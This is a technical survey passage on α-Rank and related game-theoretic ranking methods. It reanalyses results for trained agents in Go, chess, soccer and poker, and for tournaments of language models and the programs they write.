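This comparison covers only two-player zero-sum games, where α-Rank has the least advantage over Nash. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) included games with more players in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of a meta-solver, then simplified the best result by hand. The simplified version shifts probability towards agents that earn more than the average of the set. Both the simplified and unsimplified versions were among the top three meta-solvers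 in all 18 games tested. On random games with three to five players, regret usually stopped falling before the halfway point under α-Rank, PRD and equal weights, but kept falling under the new solvers.

α-Rank's plateau may come partly from how regret is measured. According to Li and colleagues, PSRO typically uses the same solver to choose training opponents and to calculate regret. But α-Rank's mixture can have positive regret even when the set contains every strategy, as in the running example at infinite α. The results on random games therefore don't show how good the strategies found with α-Rank were.

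α-Rank is still competitive with the older meta-solvers, but it is no longer the best training target in games where researchers have compared it with newer ones. Neither 2026 comparison used the preference-based response, and both measured success by closeness to a Nash equilibrium, which α-Rank doesn't aim for. The random games were also constant-sum, so they leave open how α-Rank compares in games where players can gain together.

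Changing the meta-solver may not prevent overfitting. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each new agent as a program. The paper suggests that the equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the newest agent, so the next program may beat that agent but do badly against the rest. α-Rank can have the same problem when a new agent beats all the others.

### One budget for new agents and better estimates

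Each new agent has to play the existing ones. If each of K players goes from n agents to n + 1, the table gains (n + 1)^K − n^K profiles. At 100 games per profile, as in the poker experiments, one more round takes 100 × [(n + 1)^K − n^K] games.

| Agents per player before the round | Games needed, two players | Games needed, three players |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,100 | 33,100 |
| 20 | 4,100 | 126,100 |

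Games played on new profiles can't make the estimates for old ones more precise, and imprecise estimates also affect training. If sampling error puts A far ahead in the running example, the next agent will train almost entirely against A.

With a Nash meta-solver, an analyst can compare the error from inaccurate win rates with the error from missing strategies. If every win rate is accurate to within 2 percentage points, a player could gain at most 4 points by switching from the estimated equilibrium to another agent in the set. If the newest trained agent beats the equilibrium mixture by 8 points, missing strategies are the bigger problem, and the analyst should add the agent. If new agents gain only 1 point, more simulations are probably a better use of the budget. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) separates the same two errors, with one bound for switches within the discovered set and a separate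 "discovery gap" for strategies outside it.

The step that takes the most computation depends on the game. In soccer, each round of training took a billion learning steps, while each entry in the table took 10 to 100 matches. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) report in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* that estimating payoffs is the bottleneck in simulations of network attacks. Their method simulates the payoffs that matter most to the equilibrium and predicts the others with a model trained on all earlier simulations.

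They prove that payoff errors against an opposing agent affect a player's regret only in proportion to how often the opponent's equilibrium strategy uses that agent. Suppose the attacker and the defender have 40 agents each and the equilibrium uses five of each. We then only need to simulate every defender against the five equilibrium attackers and every attacker against the five equilibrium defenders, which is 40 × 5 + 40 × 5 − 25 = 375 profiles instead of 1,600. Errors in the other 1,225 can't affect either player's regret within the set.

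The analyst doesn't know in advance which agents the equilibrium uses, so the method estimates them by solving many plausible versions of the table. It also simulates some profiles at random. At equal budgets, it found equilibria with lower regret than did minimum-regret-first search or an information-gain method. Lanier and colleagues attribute 62% of the improvement over random sampling to the predictions and 38% to the choice of profiles. On a fixed strategy set, where the model has no earlier rounds to learn from, minimum-regret-first search was better at low budgets.

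Single-population α-Rank allows a similar saving, because results between two agents outside the sink don't affect the scores. With 40 agents and a sink of five, only 185 of the 780 pairings matter. But if the agents beat one another in cycles that include the whole set, every pairing matters, and each new agent increases the work needed to estimate the ranking.

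## Results on trained agents for Go, chess, soccer and poker

Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) applied α-Rank to six payoff tables from five games. The agents are long out of date, but the results show how the method behaves on tables that nobody designed as illustrations. The scores below are for large α.

| Game | Agents | Ranked first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 7 versions of AlphaGo | the full system | 1.00 |
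| Chess | 56 snapshots of AlphaZero | the last snapshot | 0.39 |
| Simulated soccer | 10 teams | team C | 0.42 |
| Kuhn poker, three players | 4 per player (64 profiles) | (2, 3, 3) | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker, four players | 4 per player (256 profiles) | (3, 3, 3, 2) | 0.08 |
| Leduc poker, two players | 3 per player (9 profiles) | (0, 0) | 1.00 |

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo chose its moves with a policy network, a value network and rollouts (quick simulated games played to the end). The seven versions used one, two or all three. The full system won at least 95% of its games against every other version, so α-Rank gives it the whole score and the other six zero.

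In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) had already reached the same conclusion from the same win rates by plotting the replicator dynamics. Each plot shows only three agents, so covering every combination of three takes 35 plots for the seven versions and would take 27,720 for the 56 chess agents, while α-Rank covers all the agents in one calculation.

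The Elo ratings published by AlphaGo's developers also put the full system first, at 2890. Unlike α-Rank, they separate the other six versions, from 2416 for the one with a policy network and rollouts down to 1457 for rollouts alone. An analyst can get a full order from α-Rank by removing the top agent, recalculating, and repeating. Because the published win rates contain no cycle, this gives exactly the Elo order, so α-Rank adds nothing to Elo on this table.

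The well-known cycle appears only when the comparison includes the rival program Zen alongside the value-network and policy-network versions of AlphaGo. Tuyls and colleagues plot it as an example of what Elo can't show, but the evidence for it is weak. The value version won 40% of its games against Zen, with a published 95% interval from 12% to 77%, which is about what two wins in five games would give. If the value version is actually stronger than Zen, there is no cycle, and its infinite-α score among the three programs is 1 instead of one third.

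With 63 to 133 games for each pair among three versions, Tuyls and colleagues could also be at least 78% sure that no player would gain more than 30 percentage points by switching away from the top version. Such bounds are very cautious, and the full system's lead is too large for sampling error to matter.

### AlphaZero chess

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and the 56 snapshots all come from one training run. The table lists every snapshot whose score doesn't round to zero.

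| Share of training completed | Score |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0.39 |
| 93.9% | 0.22 |
| 98.7% | 0.19 |
| 94.7% | 0.14 |
| 86.4% | 0.05 |
| 88.8% | 0.01 |

Omidshafiei and colleagues compared these scores with the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium. Both methods give weight only to late snapshots, but the weights differ for some of them. The researchers also note that the snapshot at 86.4% outranks several later ones, including those at 90.3% and 93.3%.

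This is weak evidence that training made the network worse. A snapshot scores well if it beats an opponent that the population often uses, even if it loses to most of the others. For example, suppose the snapshot at 86.4% lost to four agents, and the only high-scoring agent it beat was the snapshot at 98.7%. Balancing the flows at infinite α would give it a score of 0.19/4, or about 0.05.

The last snapshot's score of 0.39 implies that it lost to or tied with at least one earlier snapshot, because an agent that beat all the others would get the whole score. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends payoff tables partly for this reason. When agents learn from playing one another, a learning curve can look flat while the agents go round a cycle longer than the period plotted.

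The snapshots at 93.3% and 93.9% are close together in the same run, yet one scores about zero and the other comes second with 0.22. The network may have changed enough in between to reverse a few results, or one snapshot may have been luckier in close matchups. The scores don't show which explanation is right because the calculation treats the win rates as exact. They also depend on how often the network was saved, since near-copies of one snapshot can raise the score of whatever beats it.

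### Simulated soccer

The soccer table comes from *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019). Teams of two play in a physics simulator, and a match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds. The researchers had no hand-written programs or human players to measure their agents against, so they needed a way to choose good opponents from ten teams they had trained by different methods. They distrusted Elo because redundant teams can distort its ratings.

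Nash averaging gave weight to only three teams. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Draws count for both sides in these figures, so the margins are smaller than they look.

α-Rank puts the same three teams on top, but it also gives positive scores to three others. C has 0.42, A 0.17, B 0.16, G 0.14, J 0.07 and F 0.04, and the other four teams have zero. Omidshafiei and colleagues found many cycles in the table and regard the longer list as an advantage of their method. The two methods differ because an equilibrium needs only a mixture that no team beats, whereas α-Rank includes every team that the population keeps returning to.

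C's large lead depends on results involving teams G, J and F, which have no weight in Nash averaging. Without those teams, A, B and C would tie at infinite α.

Sampling error is a minor problem. Liu, Lever and colleagues ran a million matches, roughly 20,000 per pair if spread evenly. The goal difference in a match is always −1, 0 or 1, so the standard error of each pair's average is at most about 0.007 goals.

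Playing more matches couldn't settle whether three or six teams should get a positive score, because there is no independent measure of which teams are best. Omidshafiei and colleagues mostly check their rankings against training time and earlier analyses of the same tables. If two methods agree on one table, they summarise it similarly, but their agreement isn't evidence of how the agents would do against other opponents. A more informative test would be to rank the agents by their results against one set of opponents and see whether the ranking predicts their results against another.

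Later projects still use the older methods. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) used Nash averaging to decide which players to keep during training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives win-rate tables and Elo ratings for populations trained with PSRO and related methods.

### Kuhn and Leduc poker

The poker experiments test α-Rank in games where players have different roles. In Kuhn poker, agent 0 plays at random, and three rounds of fictitious play produced agents 1 to 3. With three players, the profile where everyone uses agent 3, the most trained, ranks second, and α-Rank's Markov chain spends 14% of its time there. With four players, the equivalent profile ranks fifth, with 6%.

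The ranking could still be correct despite these results. Fictitious play trains each agent only as a reply to its predecessors and is designed to produce a good average over all rounds, not a good final agent. Agent 3 therefore needn't be the strongest.

In the four-player game, the 12 highest-ranked profiles account for 60% of the time. Within them, the fourth player uses agent 1 for 24% of the total time, agent 2 for 22% and agent 3 for 14%. None of the 12 includes the random agent. The top five profiles all score between 0.06 and 0.08, so their order means little. Neither Elo nor Nash averaging covers games like this, so α-Rank has no standard alternative here and there is less to check its results against.

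Tuyls and colleagues print the whole payoff table for Leduc poker. It covers three agents for each player, which PSRO produced in its first few rounds. The first number in each cell is the first player's average payoff in chips.

| First player's agent | second uses 0 | second uses 1 | second uses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.26, 0.02 | −2.06, −1.72 | −1.65, −1.43 |
| 1 | −4.77, −0.13 | −4.02, −3.54 | −5.96, −2.30 |
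| 2 | −2.71, −1.77 | −2.52, −2.94 | −6.10, 1.06 |

The first player does best with agent 0 whatever the second player does, and the second player's best response to agent 0 is also agent 0. The profile (0, 0) is therefore the only equilibrium and the only sink, and α-Rank assigns it all the probability. Tuyls and colleagues reached the same answer by splitting the table into two symmetric games and looking for equilibria that matched. α-Rank doesn't require this split, but the equilibrium can also be read directly from the table without it.

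The poker ranking may reflect which agents made fewer illegal moves more than which agents played better. Poker is zero-sum, but the payoffs in every cell add up to less than zero because the agents had to learn the rules and were penalized for illegal moves. The penalties total 2.24 chips at (0, 0), the lowest among the nine profiles, and reach 8.26 at (1, 2).

The score of 1 for (0, 0) is also uncertain, because each cell of the payoff table is an average over only 100 games. When the second player uses agent 0, the first player earns only 0.45 chips more with agent 0 than with agent 2. That is about one standard error of the difference if single-game payoffs have a standard deviation of 3 chips. Reversing this comparison creates a cycle and lowers the score of (0, 0) at infinite α from 1 to 0.25, below the 0.29 of (2, 0). Tuyls and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing every payoff to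 within 0.05 chips with 95% confidence would take 886,000 games per cell.

### Styles of play in a colouring game

In Koliou and Vouros's grid-colouring game, the two players have a large common interest. The researchers trained each of the 11 networks without a partner, so no network had adapted to another. The styles combine preferences for warm (W) or cool (C) colours, for blocks with few (L) or many (A) neighbours, and for using few (M) or many (E) colours.

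At α = 2, with populations of 100, α-Rank gives the most mass to the profile (WL, CA), at 0.42, followed by (W, CA) at 0.13 and (M, CA) at 0.12. At α = 10, (WL, CA) gets nearly all of the mass. This pairing makes sense because the two players seldom want the same colour or the same block. Koliou and Vouros report that two players who both preferred cool colours violated the colouring rules 23% of the time, compared with 0.05% when one player preferred warm colours and the other cool.

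The paper presents the result as a disagreement between α-Rank and Nash equilibrium, and names (L, WL) and its mirror image as the only equilibria. Its own payoff table contradicts this. At (L, WL), the first player earns 3.15 but could earn 3.22 by switching to CA, so that profile is not an equilibrium. α-Rank's top profile, (WL, CA), is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching.

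The table also provides a check on sampling error. Both players choose from the same 11 networks and move at the same time, so (WL, CA) and (CA, WL) are the same pairing with the seats swapped and should get the same score. But (CA, WL) isn't among the top six profiles, the last of which scores 0.01. WL earns 3.17 in one seating and 3.15 in the other, even though each payoff is an average over 5,000 games.

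Averaged over the two seatings, WL, W and M have the same payoff of 3.16 when paired with CA, so the simulations don't show which is CA's best partner. α-Rank magnifies tiny payoff differences. With 100 individuals, a payoff gain of 0.01 makes a takeover about 7 times as likely as its reverse at α = 2, and about 20,000 times as likely at α = 10.

Koliou and Vouros repeated the experiment on two other grids, where (C, W) and (W, CA) ranked first. When they averaged the payoffs from all three grids, (M, CA) ranked first. The finding that complementary styles work well together held across the grids, although the best pair varied.

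### Ranking training methods instead of trained agents

All these rankings are of particular trained networks. Someone choosing a training method needs to know how its networks usually perform, which a single run can't show because a different random seed may lead to a very different style of play. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat each method as one strategy. They compare 17 methods, including three simple hand-written rules, with ten seeds each. A player who chooses a method gets one of its ten agents at random. Similar agents from one method therefore share a single place in the table, unlike the 56 chess snapshots, which each had their own.

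The underlying game is a negotiation over three kinds of goods. The whole pool is worth 10 to each player, but the players value the goods differently and know only their own values. They take turns proposing a division and get nothing if they never agree. In a second version, payoffs shrink by 6.5% each round and the talks may end at random.

Li and Wellman simulated 20,000 games for every pair of agents. They then drew ten seeds for each method with replacement and built a payoff table from the draw, repeating this a million times. The resulting intervals account for luck in training, which an analyst can't measure by resampling the games of a single network.

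Li and Wellman rank the methods by NE-regret against the maximum-entropy equilibrium. They argue that a plain average gives too much weight to weak opponents, which a player is less likely to meet than rational ones. They make an exception when an analyst has reason to expect opponents with particular flaws. Their choice is conventional, since Wellman and colleagues describe Nash equilibrium as by far the most common solution concept in EGTA.

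The same four methods ranked highest in both versions of the game, in the same order, and three of them search ahead while playing. The intervals for the top two overlap, so their order is uncertain. In the first version, a method that added search to networks trained by ordinary self-play ranked third by average payoff but only eighth by NE-regret. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent against partners of varying skill, rose from 14th in the first version to 6th in the second, whose rules give players more reason to agree quickly.

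NE-regret has two advantages over α-Rank for this purpose. It separates weak methods from one another, whereas α-Rank at large α gives zero to every agent outside the sinks. It also shows how large the differences between methods are. In the first version, the fourth-placed method falls short of the equilibrium payoff by 0.09 and the fifth by 0.35. Knowing these sizes would help somebody decide whether a method that uses fewer resources is good enough.

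The drawback is that it is hard to find an equilibrium and to choose one when there are several. Li and Wellman could approximate the maximum-entropy equilibrium because their tables had two players and 17 strategies, and even then that equilibrium isn't always unique. The same approach would be much harder for the four-player poker table.

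## Tournaments of language models and of the programs they write

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same methods to language models and the programs they write. A language-model agent includes whatever surrounds the model, such as its prompt, memory and tools, so a small change in wording can produce a different agent. Matches are also expensive to run. A 100-hand poker match between two models in Kaggle's Game Arena costs about $36, according to Plomecka and colleagues. At that price, 1,000 matches for each pair of the 28 models in the poker tournament would cost about $13 million, so researchers run far fewer.

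### Persuasion with limited fact-checking

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game in which one language model, the sender, tries to persuade another, the receiver. For example, the sender might represent a job applicant to a receiver that screens applications. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about the applicant, each a whole number from 0 to 4, and chooses which to state and whether to lie. Up to half of the facts are checkable. The receiver can make only a few checks per episode, each with a penalty, and then estimates all the facts.

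The receiver earns more when its estimates are accurate. The sender earns more when the receiver estimates some facts accurately and overestimates others. The game subtracts a penalty from the sender's payoff for each claim it makes, and the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion if a reliable check contradicts any claim.

Five models each played sender and receiver in stories about recruitment, insurance claims and used cars. Every sender met every receiver in 90 episodes with 12 facts and 90 with 24. Mahmud and colleagues ran α-Rank with α = 50 and populations of 50. They also reported mean payoffs on a scale from −1 to 1 and Bradley–Terry (BT) scores, which work like Elo ratings. Scores below 0.0005 appear as 0.

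| Role and model | Mean, 12 facts | BT | α-Rank | Mean, 24 facts | BT | α-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender: Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 1.40 | 1.000 | 0.52 | 1.35 | 0.407 |
| Sender: Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 1.14 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.68 | 0.592 |
| Sender: GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 1.06 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.001 |
| Sender: GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Sender: Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0 |
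| Receiver: Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 1.54 | 1.000 | 0.57 | 1.78 | 0.437 |
| Receiver: GPT-5 mini | 0.56 | 1.46 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.44 | 0.563 |
| Receiver: Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.48 | 1.14 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Receiver: Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Receiver: GPT-4.1 mini | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0 |

With 12 facts, Kimi as sender and Gemini as receiver form an equilibrium, and each gets the whole α-Rank score for its role. As a receiver, GPT-5 mini has a higher mean payoff than Gemini, but Gemini does slightly better against Kimi. Once nearly all the senders are Kimi, results against other senders have little effect on the α-Rank scores.

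Gemini's advantage over GPT-5 mini was small. With these settings, a takeover that raises the payoff by d is e^(2450d) times as likely as its reverse, so GPT-5 mini's exact published score of 4.4 × 10⁻¹² implies that it earned only about 0.011 less than Gemini against Kimi. An average over 90 episodes is unlikely to measure such a small difference reliably. The difference would amount to two standard errors only if the gap between the two receivers' payoffs had a standard deviation of about 0.05 from episode to episode. If more episodes reversed the order, GPT-5 mini would probably receive nearly all of the score.

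With 24 facts, the best choices form a cycle:

- Against Grok, Gemini is a better receiver than GPT-5 mini.
- Against Gemini, Kimi is a better sender than Grok.
- Against Kimi, GPT-5 mini is a better receiver than Gemini.
- Against GPT-5 mini, Grok is a better sender than Kimi.

The cycle printed in the paper skips the pairing of Kimi with Gemini, but a process that switches one player at a time has to pass through it. At infinite α, each of the four pairings would occur a quarter of the time, so the two senders would tie, as would the two receivers. The uneven scores at α = 50 come from small payoff differences. For Grok to reach 0.592, at least one of the two switches that lead away from it must raise the switching player's payoff by less than about 0.023. If sampling error reversed that switch, the cycle would disappear and Grok would get the senders' whole score.

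A fourth measure in the paper, *tournament oracle regret*, ranks a different receiver first than α-Rank does at both sizes. It is the average gap between a receiver's payoff and that of the best receiver in the same episode, reported for the sender against which this average is largest. GPT-5 mini has the lower regret with 12 facts (0.22 against 0.25), and Gemini with 24 (0.14 against 0.16). Because the measure identifies the best receiver in each episode from the payoffs themselves, it also counts good luck and overstates what a better receiver could gain.

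The stories use the same rules and differ only in wording. With 12 facts, Kimi has the highest mean payoff as a sender in recruitment, Grok in insurance and GPT-5 mini in used cars. Each pairing has only 30 episodes per story, so these differences could come from the wording or from chance. Mahmud and colleagues describe the variation between stories as minor, which is true of the payoffs, but Kimi's score of 1.000 does not show that other models led in two of the three stories.

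### One ranking from hundreds of games

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues use α-Rank to rank programs across more than 400 games. Each program chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations. Fifteen use established versions of this method. A language model produced the sixteenth by repeatedly rewriting the search code while the system tested the results. Li and colleagues repeated this process five times from scratch.

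Li and colleagues first rank the 16 programs within each game by having them play in every seat and using α-Rank to turn the average payoffs into scores. They describe this as a calculation on the response graph, which suggests that they use the infinite-α regime. That regime suits games with different scoring systems because it doesn't depend on the scale of the payoffs.

The second stage, *Soft Condorcet Optimization*, combines the games. It treats each game's ranking as a ballot and gives every program a rating r. For each ballot that places program i above program j, the method adds a penalty of

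1 / (1 + e^((rᵢ − rⱼ)/τ)),

where τ sets how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is close to 0 if i's rating is well above j's, one half if they are equal, and close to 1 if it is well below. Minimizing the total therefore approximates minimizing the number of contradicted comparisons.

This solves the problem of incompatible scoring systems but discards some of what α-Rank calculated. A game where two programs score 0.34 and 0.33 counts the same as one where they score 1 and 0. When one program beats all the others, the exact limit leaves the other 15 tied at zero, and only the small perturbations that some software adds can put them in order. In games with several sinks, the ballot may also depend on how the software takes the limit.

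The final ratings can't represent a cycle, although α-Rank can do so within each game. Suppose one game ranks three programs X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Then X ranks above Y in two of the three games, Y above Z in two, and Z above X in two. Any single order contradicts at least four of the nine pairwise comparisons. Three orders tie at four, and Soft Condorcet Optimization gives no basis for choosing among them.

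The table gives results with 50 milliseconds per move, averaged over the five runs. PUCT is the version of tree search used in AlphaZero.

| Games | Number | New program's rating | Best established rating | Share of games in which the new program ranks above PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used to develop the program | 50 | 509.3 | 506.8 | 65% |
| unseen, designed by people | 19 | 509.4 | 506.6 | 62% |
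| generated by computer | 360 | 509.0 | 506.9 | 70% |
| played with neural networks | 17 | 508.9 | 508.1 | 53% |

The rating scale runs from 0 to 1,000, but the method places all the programs in a narrow band. Li and colleagues therefore also report how often one program ranks above another. The clearest result is for the 360 generated games. The new program has no clear advantage over PUCT with neural networks, because it ranks higher 53% of the time with a standard error of 8 percentage points. On the 19 unseen games, Li and colleagues report that it ranks above each established program more often than not, but the smallest majority is 52%, or about ten games. They also highlight one run out of five, which came first in all four groups. They chose that run for its consistency, so the average over all five is a fairer guide.

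Two other tests don't depend on which programs are in the tournament. In Leduc poker, the new search method with 100 simulated continuations per move was harder to exploit than PUCT with 1,000. But against specialized programs on their easiest settings, it scored 32–41% in Othello and no more than 10% in small-board Go and 7% in chess. On stronger settings, the specialized programs won nearly every game. So although the new method is the best of 16 similar search methods, it doesn't play these games especially well.

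### An even split between two agents

Bailey (2025), in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, applied α-Rank to questions that have no agreed answers. Language models played seven roles, such as an economist and an advocate of Indigenous rights, and discussed nine questions about carbon markets for five rounds each. Some versions could take notes, search the web or rewrite parts of their own prompts. In each contest afterwards, two versions of the same role answered the same question, and GPT-4.1 judged which answer was better. The paper reports 1,000 contests per tournament in one place and 800 in another.

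Among five versions of the model Qwen3, the two that could rewrite their prompts each scored 0.5, with Elo ratings of 1316 and 1294. In a tournament that combined Qwen3 with OpenAI's o4-mini, two versions of o4-mini each scored 0.5, although their Elo ratings were 1451 and 1376. In both tournaments, every other version scored zero. Bailey describes the first pair as co-dominant and interprets a divided score as a sign of cycles.

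A cycle needs at least three agents, so it can't explain an even split between two. Under the Bradley–Terry fit, the higher-rated of the two should win about 55% of their decided contests in the first tournament and 61% in the combined one. If α is large enough to reduce all the other agents' scores to zero, an edge of this size should put one of the two clearly ahead.

Bailey used a modified α-Rank in which players prefer switches with larger gains and α is set where the scores stop changing. An exact split could occur if the two agents tied in their direct contests, or if they never met and the software recorded an even result. It could also occur if the software gave an agent zero against its own copy, because one player would then gain by choosing a different agent from the other, who would gain by choosing the same one, as in matching pennies. The split is therefore weak evidence that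 the agents are equally good.

The judge, GPT-4.1, adds another source of error, which more contests wouldn't remove. People who judged a random fifth of the contests agreed with it 80% of the time.

### Bargaining and the value of simple opponents

Other researchers analyse similar tables without α-Rank. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues studied how language models divide items that each side values differently. They treated each model as one strategy, estimated the payoff table, and evaluated the models against the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium, using bootstrap intervals to show the uncertainty. The strategy set also included hand-written and specially trained negotiators.

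These additions matter because language models may behave alike. Suppose a model L always agrees to an even split and earns 5 against its own copy. If every agent in the table behaves like L, no player seems able to gain by switching. Now add a program T that earns 7 against L, leaves L with 3, and earns nothing against its own copy because neither side gives way. A player facing L now gains 2 by switching to T. The symmetric equilibrium uses L 60% of the time and T 40%, and the expected payoff falls from 5 to 4.2.

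A trained negotiator can find weaknesses in a model that the person writing a simple rule didn't think of. Simple rules are also useful because their behavior is known in advance. If a model loses to a program that never lowers its demand, the analyst knows that the model fails to resist that kind of pressure.

The example also shows why the choice of method matters in bargaining. The single-population version of α-Rank leaves out how a strategy does against copies of itself, so at large α it gives T the whole score, even though a population using only T earns nothing. The two-population version gives L and T one half each, because the process spends its time in the two profiles where one side is stubborn and the other gives way.

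### Choosing a model as a move

Mammadli and colleagues use the payoff table to study the choice of model itself. Two companies each have ten models and choose one in every round, without seeing the other's choice. The researchers tested several automatic methods for choosing a model in the five classic games.

The best method, Thompson sampling, uses past rounds to estimate how good each model might be and tends to pick the most promising one. It still did worse than always using the best single model. In Cournot Duopoly, a game about setting production levels, it scored 47.7 out of 100, while the best single model scored 72.6. Looking up the best reply to a known opponent model scored 80.7. If a company knows which opponent it will face, the relevant row or column of the table is more useful than any overall ranking.

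The order of the models depends on what the payoff includes. These scores weight game results and low cost equally. In Stag Hunt, Qwen3.5 35B ranked first of the ten models on results alone but eighth when cost counted for half.

The number of runs needed also differs from game to game. Mammadli and colleagues checked how many runs put 95% of model pairs in the same order as 300 runs did. Cournot Duopoly needed 20 and Colonel Blotto needed 200. The Blotto figure may be too low, because the 200 runs were among the 300 and the two orderings would partly agree for that reason alone. MixTalk's 90 episodes per pairing might be enough for some comparisons and far too few for others. The tests with automatic selection used only one series of 300 rounds for each matchup, so they give less information about variation between runs.

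### What counts as one agent

In Bailey's combined tournament, o4-mini had an Elo rating of 1173 with no additions and 1451 after taking part in the discussions with notes, web search and the ability to rewrite its prompt. This 278-point difference is larger than the 197-point difference between o4-mini and Qwen3 without additions. A ranking that listed only model names would not show the larger difference.

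Mahmud and colleagues improved Grok as a receiver by adding advice to its prompt about how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim. With 24 facts, its mean payoff rose by 6.5%, mainly because it spent less on checking. That would raise its 0.50 to about 0.53, roughly halfway to GPT-5 mini's 0.56. They tested the new prompt on messages senders had written for the old one, so the result doesn't show how senders would respond if they knew about the change.

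Models with nearly the same name can behave in opposite ways. Mammadli and colleagues found that Granite 4.1 8B took the risky option in 96% of rounds of Chicken, while the 3B and 30B versions never did. The same name may also refer to different models over time. Bailey gives the date of the o4-mini version used, which makes the agent easier to identify than a general name such as "Gemini 3 Flash Preview" would. Repeating a ranking also requires the prompts, the sampling settings, and the code that connects each model to the game.

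Game Arena fixes the version of each model and treats a change to the connecting code as a new entry. When Plomecka and colleagues updated that code, they retested eight models in 34,725 games. Merging the old and new results would have saved money, but each entry would have combined results from two different agents.

### Changing the agents or the number of plays

Game Arena, which uses a Bradley–Terry model instead of α-Rank, provides the best test of whether rankings stay stable as the pool changes. Its tournament grew from 23 models to 39. Among the 15 original entries that hadn't changed, only two of the 105 pairs switched order, and none moved by more than one place. The scheduler used 81,636 games to add the 16 new models, instead of the 223,160 needed to give every pairing its full quota.

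α-Rank could react much more strongly to the same additions. Gemini 4 Carbon now leads the combined Elo table by 63 points, which corresponds to a predicted score of 59% against second place. If it also beat every other model in direct comparison, α-Rank at infinite α would give it the whole score and leave the other 38 with nothing.

In MixTalk with 24 facts, the winning receiver could depend on which sender is removed. Without Kimi, the cycle would stop at Grok and Gemini, so Gemini should get nearly all of the receivers' score. If Grok were removed instead, the cycle would stop at Kimi and GPT-5 mini, and GPT-5 mini should get nearly all of it. Readers would therefore learn more from rankings recalculated without each sender in turn than from the difference between 0.563 and 0.437.

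Bailey's tournaments also show that an agent's score depends on the pool. The version of o4-mini that only had notes scored 0.25 among five versions of o4-mini. The same agent scored 0.5 in the combined tournament, which left out two of those versions and added three of Qwen3. The contests were new, however, so chance may also have contributed. Bailey describes a bootstrap over contests to measure that uncertainty. Li and colleagues vary the time limit and the newly written program, but they always compare that program with the same 15 established programs.

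Plomecka and colleagues tested how many games are needed by replaying a complete chess tournament, in which 18 models had played 6,120 games. Their scheduler used only 1,462 of those games and put 1.1% of the pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 2.1% when they spread the same number of games evenly. The correct order here is the Bradley–Terry ranking from the full tournament, so these figures don't show whether the smaller sample would be enough for α-Rank.
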